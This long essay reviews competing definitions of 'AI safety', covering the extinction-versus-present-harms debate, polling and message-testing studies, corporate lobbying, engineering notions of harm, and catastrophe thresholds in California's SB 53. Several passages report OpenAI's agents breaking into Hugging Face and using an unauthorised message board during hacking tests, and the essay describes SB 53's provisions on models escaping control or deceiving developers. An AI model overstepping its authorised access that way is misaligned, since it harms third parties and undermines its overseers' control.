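Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, complains that politicians, newspapers and technology entrepreneurs increasingly present AI safety as the prevention of extinction. She worries that the public will conclude that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and that to practical lawmakers it will sound like science fiction. Nerlich (2024), in the University of Nottingham blog post *AI safety*, writes that people must be working on the safety of AI in trains, hospitals and banks, but that the experts who get public attention are those who connect safety with existential risk.

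No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people what they take "AI safety" to mean. The closest is Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), which asked American adults what technology first comes to mind when they think about AI. The most common answer was chatbots, and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. But people who associate "AI" with chatbots may still associate "AI safety" with killer robots.

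Pollsters use the word "safety" in different ways. Gallup has asked Americans about rules for "AI safety and data security", a phrase that probably makes people think of stolen passwords before extinction. YouGov sorted what British people wanted to tell AI companies into 14 themes, including "Safety and catastrophic risk" and a separate theme for misuse and online harms. These labels show how pollsters classify opinions about AI, but not what respondents would call safety. Researchers could find out cheaply by asking a thousand people which of several cases, such as the railway chatbot or a car that brakes too late, they consider AI safety issues.

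### The distraction claim

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The journal *Nature* soon urged people in an editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm.

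*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial as arguing that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for more powerful AI, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens calls to regulate them. Such talk also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, according to the editorial. Timnit Gebru made a similar charge in June 2023, calling the warnings a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies.

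Swoboda and colleagues split the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into steps. Such talk would first have to increase hype and investment, give executives control of policy debates, let companies steer discussion towards the future, or lead politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. These effects would then have to draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of these steps. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

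One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, but readers can check most of the reasoning themselves. A bigger weakness is that the examples show only that politicians still dealt with present harms, not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

An experiment can make that comparison, at least for individuals. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the studies by recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

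Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

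The table shows how much the existential headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. Capability is rated from 1 to 5 and everything else from 1 to 10. Because three or four of the 69 preregistered hypotheses would look significant by chance alone, Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple testing. An asterisk marks the effects that remained significant.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
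|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk and, if anything, slightly more worried about AI's capability to do immediate harm. The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which only just missed significance after the correction. It didn't reappear in Study 3. The published figures for that study imply a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely. Whichever headlines they saw, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

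The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a summary from the University of Zurich, where she and Gilardi work, that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

Her caution makes sense because the distraction claim is largely about institutions. A participant can rate two dangers at 9 out of 10, but an editor with room for one story has to choose between them. If a newspaper that runs ten stories about AI a week raises the number about extinction from one to five, its reporters might investigate fewer unfair loans even if its readers worry about them as much as ever. A parliamentary committee with time for only six hearings also has to choose.

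The control group was also not fully neutral, because by February 2024 everybody in the study had lived through a year of warnings about extinction. If those warnings had already distracted people, they would have distracted both groups, and comparing the groups wouldn't reveal it. The study also can't show what happens to someone who reads such stories for years, because participants read only five headlines and answered a questionnaire immediately afterwards. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

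Talk of extinction hasn't stopped legislators from acting on present harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology entrepreneur on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several examples. California passed the first state law on AI companion chatbots, and Britain extended its Online Safety Act to chatbots after people used xAI's Grok to make intimate deepfake images. Talk of extinction could still have delayed some of these laws or taken time away from others.

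### Do doubters reject safety measures?

Many people who reject extinction forecasts don't seem to reject safety measures. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement and 26% disagreed. The most common objection, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. These respondents made up about 9% of everyone surveyed, and believing that climate change is more urgent doesn't give them a reason to oppose testing AI.

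The most relevant recent evidence comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI as they heard them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round people supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. It recommends campaigning for measures including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

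People were harder to persuade about catastrophe itself. The first script gave the fears of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry, which worked fairly well with liberals but not with conservatives. The second script described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them. Engagious made other changes between the rounds, such as admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood, so the break-in may not fully explain the difference. Focus groups also can't show how common an opinion is among voters.

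Larger polls support the finding about policy. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 14%, with support across parties. The institute favours regulation, but other pollsters have found similar results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted careful development and two in ten wanted to go fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

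The figures of 78% wanting mandatory standards and 59% agreeing with the extinction statement come from different polls in different years. If both held for one group, at least 19% of that group would want mandatory standards without agreeing with the statement. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that doubters reject safety measures as a whole.

None of these polls tests whether arguing from extinction causes resistance. That would require proposing the same policy to two similar groups, citing extinction to one and present harms to the other. Researchers have come closer by testing which messages make people act.

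Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while existential risk came last of six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect an AI takeover with anything in their own lives.

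A British trial in March 2026 had a similar result. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the research group Social Change Lab gave 3,467 adults material to read about different AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58 and extinction 14. The post also reports that about 300 people came to the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns about extinction, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town.

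These are good reasons for a campaign to start with something other than extinction. But they are only weak evidence of resistance, because a message can come last and still win some people over. The method Trippenbach and colleagues used makes this especially hard to judge, since every preference for one message counts against another. Even if all 18 messages had persuaded people, some would have scored badly. Trippenbach and Scala also work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, so they were looking for the strongest message, not testing whether the weakest one did harm.

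The argument from extinction may also work better on politicians than on voters. According to the forum post, three people at the campaign group ControlAI used the argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. Some of them may have been sympathetic already, but their support counts against Kasirzadeh's fear that lawmakers would dismiss the subject as science fiction.

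AI researchers don't divide neatly into believers and opponents either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems would seek resources whatever their goals. Most of the experts therefore thought the risk deserved concern without knowing the name of a central argument for it. Among those who objected, one thought current methods would never lead to general AI, and another was more worried about "evil corporations" than evil machines.

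*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 types of risk worried them most over the five years to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power, at 23.5%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. A campaign about any single risk would therefore leave out most experts' main concerns, although some of the risks they chose could lead to an existential catastrophe.

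Opponents of regulation often rely on a different argument, one that doesn't require any view on extinction. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House adviser David Sacks have all warned that rules could make America lose its technological lead. When the firm asked 1,741 registered voters about this trade-off in February 2026, they chose the rules.

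### What companies say and what they lobby for

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that companies talk about existential risk to look responsible and avoid pressure over the harm they already do. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this would be sensible, because frightening politicians about AI invites regulation. They also point out that companies respond to present harms when those harms damage their brands. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the image feature offline.

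Companies' responses to legislation are a better test than their speeches of whether they use talk of extinction as cover. If they do, they should welcome rules about catastrophes, which cost them little today, and fight rules about current products. Some of what happened in California in 2025 fits this prediction. Technology trade groups opposed a bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots, and Governor Newsom vetoed it, although he signed a milder chatbot law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

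But other companies didn't welcome the catastrophe rules. While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed up to European or federal arrangements. Its chief executive, Altman, had signed the statement on extinction two years earlier. OpenAI is therefore critics' best example of a gap between warnings and lobbying, but the gap concerns rules on catastrophe as well as rules on present products.

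Political spending also counts against the idea that AI companies use fear of extinction to keep attention on the distant future. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* mentions a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has long ridiculed the idea that AI will kill everyone, so he can't be using that fear as cover. The paper also mentions a $20 million donation to a group that opposes the fund. The donation came from Anthropic, whose leaders talk about catastrophe a great deal. Amodei also warned in January 2026 that AI could cause extreme inequality, which doesn't keep attention on the distant future.

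Critics have a stronger case when they say that executives prefer to regulate themselves. The accord that six of them signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. In Britain, according to the same post, AI companies and their allies have had more than 530 ministerial-level meetings and outnumbered every other voice by 8.7 to 1. That gives them extensive access whether they talk about extinction, jobs or growth. Talk of extinction may help some companies look responsible, but there is little evidence that their influence depends on it.

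### What the broad definition costs

A broad definition of safety creates political problems of its own. In March 2024 a committee that advises the White House on AI held a panel on what "AI safety" should include. An attendee told Albergotti that if the term included political issues such as content moderation, it might come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI".

Gemini had recently given conservatives an example by depicting America's founding fathers as Black. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a critic of content moderation, told Albergotti that people were confusing the terms on purpose. He thought preventing the end of civilisation was obviously different from deciding how many women in headscarves should appear in pictures of car mechanics, and that advocates of diversity benefited from blurring the two. Christiano had similarly worried about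 a backlash against alignment.

Krueger thinks this backlash has since happened. He says the Trump administration and technology interests conflated safety with "wokeness" and used this to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots, human disempowerment and extinction. This was easier because early safety work on language models had focused on racial and gender bias. Krueger adds that later studies found models biased against conservatives, so people in both parties had reason to care about bias. He isn't sure how well the attack has worked.

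The definition seems to have persuaded governments more than voters. But both the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, although the British government gave its own reasons. A survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025 found that AI "is not a polarized issue", according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026). Respondents also listed safety, transparency and accountability among the values that should guide AI research. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans view AI science more negatively than climate science but are less politically divided over it.

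These surveys could still miss a modest loss of support. A better test would be to describe the same policies to a group of conservatives, as "AI safety" for half of them and "AI security" for the other half. Most of the polls are about policies such as testing AI systems and reporting incidents, and support might fall if "safety" also covered decisions about what chatbots may say on race or gender.

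A narrow definition would have protected the word "safety" from some of these attacks, since Solana treats existential risk as a separate and more serious matter. But it would not have helped people worried about unemployment, who would have needed another word for their concern. It would also have attracted different opponents. The *Nature* editorial called talk of existential risk "fearmongering", and *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* piece in which critics said such claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

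Some people on the left dislike the broad definition too. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, objected to Kamala Harris's speech even though it included the harms he cares about. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), he argues that once governments treat these harms as safety issues, they will respond with audits, standards and reports, but leave in place the surveillance and weak bargaining power of workers that make AI profitable.

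He bases his warning on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from "lawless violence" by white mobs. Murakawa argues that this made *lawful* violence seem acceptable, and so led reformers to modernise the police and check whether officers had followed procedure. By analogy, a warehouse could pass a safety audit of the software that sets its workers' pace without giving them any say over that pace. One historical parallel can't show that this will happen with AI, and workers might use the audit's findings to bargain for a slower pace.

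## Which other definitions have been proposed, and do they do better?

People who reject the narrow definition need an alternative. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety to cover every kind of harm from AI. Many safety engineers start from an older idea of safety, mainly about physical damage. Legislators and companies have set numerical thresholds for catastrophe. Critch kept "AI safety" broad and gave work on existential risk a separate name. The table applies these four approaches to the six cases used earlier to test the narrow definition.

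| Case | Any harm from AI | Engineers' older definition | California's threshold for catastrophe | Separate names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's AI unfairly refuses loans to one ethnic group | Inside | Outside | Outside | AI safety |
| A chatbot encourages delusions and contributes to a death | Inside | Inside | Outside | AI safety |
| Terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills 500 million | Inside | Inside, but as a security matter | Inside | AI safety |
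| A dictatorship uses AI to rule the world permanently | Inside | Only its violence | Depends how it takes power | AI existential safety, if lost potential counts |
| AI surveillance ends progress, but people live well | Unclear | Outside | Outside | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Inside | Unclear | Conduct covered, harm probably too small | AI safety |

The pandemic is the only case that all four approaches clearly cover, and the narrow definition leaves it out.

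### Any harm from AI

Harding and Kirk-Giannini call their definition "the Safety Conception". They defend it as the best concept of AI safety to have, whatever people mean by the term now. Their two tests are whether a concept explains why typical AI safety research belongs in one field and whether it helps to reduce harm from AI. They compare their definition with two rivals. One limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. This is broader than the narrow definition because it includes large-scale terrorism. The other limits the field to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

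On the first test, they ask what connects a philosopher who studies whether intelligent agents tend to seek power with a programmer who writes software to detect unusual inputs. They answer that both are trying to prevent harm. Limiting the field to engineering methods would leave out the philosopher, and limiting it to catastrophe would leave out much of the programmer's work, since most technical research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A focus on catastrophe would also hide the causes that catastrophic and lesser harms share. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because they learned from texts containing both.

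This test is less decisive than it looks, because people disagree about which research is typical. Someone who holds the narrow definition could say that detecting unusual inputs belongs to the field when it is part of a plan to prevent extinction, and that other work on it was never central. Problems with the same cause can also belong to different fields. Rust weakens both bridges and ships, and a chemist who studies it can help both bridge builders and shipbuilders, though they work in separate fields.

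For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm from AI they are likely to prevent. The second considers only projects on future catastrophes, and the third only engineering projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because the others reject some projects without comparing them. They conclude that any other way of setting priorities would probably do worse too.

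The best choice from a full list can't be worse than the best choice from part of it, but the argument assumes that a broadly defined field would choose the best projects. Suppose three funders can each pay for ten projects, and each project on present harms would prevent ten deaths on average. The table shows how many deaths each funder would prevent if only the projects on present harms could show results within two years.

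| What the funder pays for | If a catastrophe project prevents 50 deaths on average | If it prevents 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only catastrophe projects | 500 | 20 |
| Whatever prevents the most deaths | 500 | 100 |
| Whatever shows results within two years | 100 | 100 |

The funder that ranks projects by merit never does worse than the others. But if funders with a broad remit behave like the one in the last row, a narrow remit could prevent five times as many deaths as a broad one, or only a fifth as many. Which remit is better depends on how institutions behave and how much research on catastrophes achieves. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no data on either.

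Ranking by merit also requires a common scale. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, but there is no agreed way to compare that with 8,000 unfairly refused loans. Institutions often avoid the comparison. The Future of Life Institute's index gives existential safety and current harms equal weight. When the British institute dropped bias in 2025, the government explained that it wanted to focus on risks with security implications, so it chose by subject rather than by expected harm.

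A narrow field has the same weakness when funders choose among its projects, because they can't measure which ones make extinction less likely. Both ways of choosing are imperfect, and the second test doesn't settle which is better.

Some of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical advice is sound whichever definition people use. They want funders to consider projects that aren't presented as preventing a catastrophe, and they want researchers who study deception by AI to learn from existing work on misinformation. A funder worried only about extinction could accept both suggestions and might find better projects as a result.

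The comfortable world without progress is the hardest case for Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. Preventing that world is AI safety work if missing out on future medicines is a harm, but not if people are harmed only when they become worse off than before. They say that AI safety researchers generally assume that an outcome is harmful, and that work questioning this often falls outside the field. Research on whether permanent stagnation is a harm might therefore not count as AI safety, even though researchers in the field would need the answer.

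### The engineers' definition and concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, compare current uses of "safety" with an older meaning from safety engineering, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health means death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. They chose this definition partly because international standards for electronic safety systems use it and engineers broadly agree on what it means.

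In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that concepts related to harm tend to widen over time, which he called "concept creep". In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression by children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. Haslam called the word's later spread to milder cases, such as single acts, "vertical creep", and its spread to new kinds of case, such as adults shunning a colleague, "horizontal creep".

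Fearnley and Habli find that the engineers' concept of safety has been stretched both vertically and horizontally in AI. The vertical stretch adds harm to people's mood and general mental wellbeing, which engineers would once have considered too mild to make a system unsafe. The horizontal stretch adds systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software or damage to democracy, and existential risk. On this account, both sides in the dispute over AI safety have stretched the concept, so people who hold the narrow definition can't claim to be defending the original meaning against activists.

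Whether existential risk is a new kind of harm depends on what "existential" means. Fearnley and Habli say it is, because it includes the loss of human autonomy and of humanity's capacity to create value. Bostrom's definition does include these losses. But an AI that killed everyone would do the same kind of harm as a faulty aircraft, on a vastly larger scale, so an engineer who wanted to prevent extinction wouldn't need to broaden the concept of harm.

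The result also depends on which earlier usage the comparison starts from. The people who popularised the term "AI safety" were worried about superintelligence, so compared with their usage, crashes by self-driving cars would be the new addition. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular, as well as tracing a change over time. Their examples from research papers, laws and official documents show that people now use the word in these ways, but not how common each use is or when it became common.

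In 2026, Ifländer and colleagues proposed broadening AI safety further to include "affective safety", which covers harm to people's relationships and ways in which AI can alienate them from their own emotions. They want rules to go beyond checking for physical injury and consider how these effects build up over time.

Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the widening is good or bad overall. One benefit they expect is better safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safe" could mean several things, a developer has to state which harms it considered, how it reduced them and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. The main drawback is that the word may become too broad to use. After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that governments had stretched safety in their declaration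 to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

Engineers have also changed their own definition of safety, which first covered people and property and later included the environment. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, mentions the question of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. Exhaust fumes physically harm people by damaging their lungs, but a buyer who asks whether a car is safe usually wants to know about crashes. So even if safety is limited to physical harm, people can still disagree about which harms count as part of a product's safety.

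### Which harms should engineers add?

In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), a University of York group that includes Habli, propose expanding the engineers' definition of AI safety to include psychological harm but not systemic harm. They would leave systemic harm to "ethical AI", a broader category that includes safety along with social, political and economic harms.

They take the regulation of social media as their model. Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, defines harm as "physical or psychological". They discuss a lawsuit in which a mother alleges that a Character.ai chatbot contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son in 2024, an allegation the company denies. They also give a less obvious example from the National Health Service, where an automated assistant called Dora conducts routine telephone consultations with patients. If Dora handles all the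 easy cases, doctors see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner.

Psychological harm in their sense includes any emotional or mental distress, even frustration. But a system is unsafe only if the risk of harm is unacceptable, so not every annoying chatbot is unsafe. They show how engineers could assess such a risk with a "bow-tie" diagram, which puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. If the event is a chatbot producing abusive text, one cause might be that its developers don't monitor it enough. More adversarial testing could help prevent the event, and limits on how much people use the chatbot could reduce the distress it causes.

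Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harms because these develop slowly and indirectly, and depend on politics, culture and the economy. Engineers can't easily estimate their likelihood by testing a model. This is a good reason to doubt that a safety assessment could predict the decline of democracy. The argument is much weaker for the bank, because it can count how many equally qualified applicants from each group its system refuses, which is probably easier than finding out whether a chatbot made somebody depressed. Khlaaf's risk assessment for biased text, with its ratings for severity and likelihood, also suggests that engineers can apply their usual methods to some kinds of bias.

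Excluding harms that engineers can't assess from AI safety would rule out much of the research on existential risk, along with research on democracy. Human extinction is physical harm, so it falls within the engineers' definition, but it might also come about slowly and indirectly, and nobody can estimate its probability from past cases.

Habli is more flexible in his own paper. He thinks discrimination and threats to democracy matter whether or not people call them safety problems, and that engineers should consider them wherever they affect the causes of harm. For instance, a safety measure shouldn't unjustly restrict people's freedom or make existing inequalities worse.

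Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that an engineering definition would exclude proposals such as licensing models according to the computing power used to train them. That is true only if engineering is limited to the machine itself. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a tradition that also analyses the people a system affects and the institutions around it, and denies that changes to a model or algorithm alone can make AI safe. A licensing rule would fit easily into that tradition, but the philosophical question of whether intelligent agents tend to seek power would fit less well, so part of the objection stands.

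### Numerical thresholds

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a threshold that people can count. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

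- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

Other thresholds are very different. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025, and later amended, required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, referred to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An incident that killed 75 people would meet California's threshold but neither of these.

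The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a minimum number of deaths. The term covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a "frontier model". Because the European definition includes fundamental rights, it could cover widespread discrimination by a general-purpose model, which California's definition excludes. But it is much harder to apply, since people have to agree on what counts as a serious effect on society.

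California's numbers let investigators settle after an accident whether the harm was large enough, without asking what humanity's potential is or whether the damage is permanent. The law's threshold of fifty people is about one in 160 million of those now alive, so it also covers many disasters that fall far short of extinction but could have the same causes.

The numbers are less useful before an accident. SB 53 doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material", so one developer could treat a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster as material while another doesn't. Anthropic's "very low" is hard to check for the same reason. The law also classes both 51 deaths and eight billion deaths as catastrophic, though a developer would need very different precautions against them. Companies may set several tiers of risk in their own policies, but the law doesn't require them to.

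The choice of number is also political. An earlier draft of the bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, and an analysis of the final bill gives the figure as 50. Legislators can change the threshold again if it works badly, which is an advantage over a definition based on humanity's potential. But the law's requirement for an annual review covers the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers who must comply, and doesn't mention the definition of catastrophic risk.

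Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. The law also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so if a chatbot contributed to 1,000 suicides in separate conversations, none of them would count towards its threshold of 50 deaths. It also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it might not cover a government that passed laws allowing it to use AI to make itself impossible to remove.

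Whether California's law covers the intrusion into Hugging Face depends on details. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack, which is on the law's list of conduct, but they killed nobody, and there is no sign that they did $1 billion of damage. A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" if a model deceives the developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This rule can apply even if nobody is injured, but it doesn't cover tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, not to deceive, so lawyers could argue about whether the agents' use of an unauthorised message board qualified.

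### Separate names within AI safety

Critch's approach removes the need to choose one threshold for everything. "AI safety" covers all six cases to the extent that they involve harm, and "AI existential safety" covers only those that threaten extinction or something comparable. A researcher can then say exactly what she is trying to prevent without implying that the biased bank system is safe.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to a separate discipline for existential risk under any name, but a separate name excludes researchers only if people use it to decide who gets invited, published or paid. The Future of Life Institute's index shows that people can avoid this, since one panel grades companies on both existential safety and current harms. But if each group of researchers had its own conferences and funders, using the same two names could lead to the separation that Harding and Kirk-Giannini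 want to avoid.

Fearnley and Habli also think some divisions are useful, because distinct fields can make it clearer who should prevent a harm and who must answer for it afterwards, and can help researchers choose suitable methods. They cite the worry about safetywashing, which is easier if "safety" means every desirable property.

The difficulty is that people divide the subject in different ways. Critch divides it by the size of the harm, and *Risk of What?* divides it by the kind of harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* divides it by intent, with safety covering accidents and security covering deliberate attacks. It gives the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the receiver notices if noise has changed a letter. But an attacker can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match, so the sender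 and receiver need a secret key to detect deliberate changes.

This distinction is useful for engineers, but it doesn't fit the Hugging Face intrusion well. The agents broke in deliberately, so Hugging Face had to respond as it would to any attack. But OpenAI hadn't meant them to, so from its point of view the intrusion was an accident. The terrorists' virus is also hard to place, because it is a security matter if judged by intent, a safety matter if judged by physical harm, and not an existential matter if judged by the size of the harm.

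New names can also lose their meaning, as "alignment" did. "AI security" already has at least two meanings. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* uses it to mean protecting an AI system from attackers who want to steal or tamper with it. The British institute's meaning includes protecting the public from people who use AI to commit fraud or build weapons, even if nobody has attacked the AI.

The term "AI existential safety" may be harder to apply to unrelated problems, since someone working on train delays could not plausibly use it to describe their work. Its meaning has also had less chance to change, because fewer people use it and it has attracted less money and government attention than "AI safety". It could still change, though, as Kamala Harris has already used "existential" to describe the loss of a healthcare plan.

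A more literal name, such as "AI extinction risk", would leave less room for this. But it would exclude a permanent dictatorship, which many people who work on existential risk want to prevent. "AI existential safety" can include such a dictatorship only if its users say so, and even Critch hasn't always used "existential" in the same sense.
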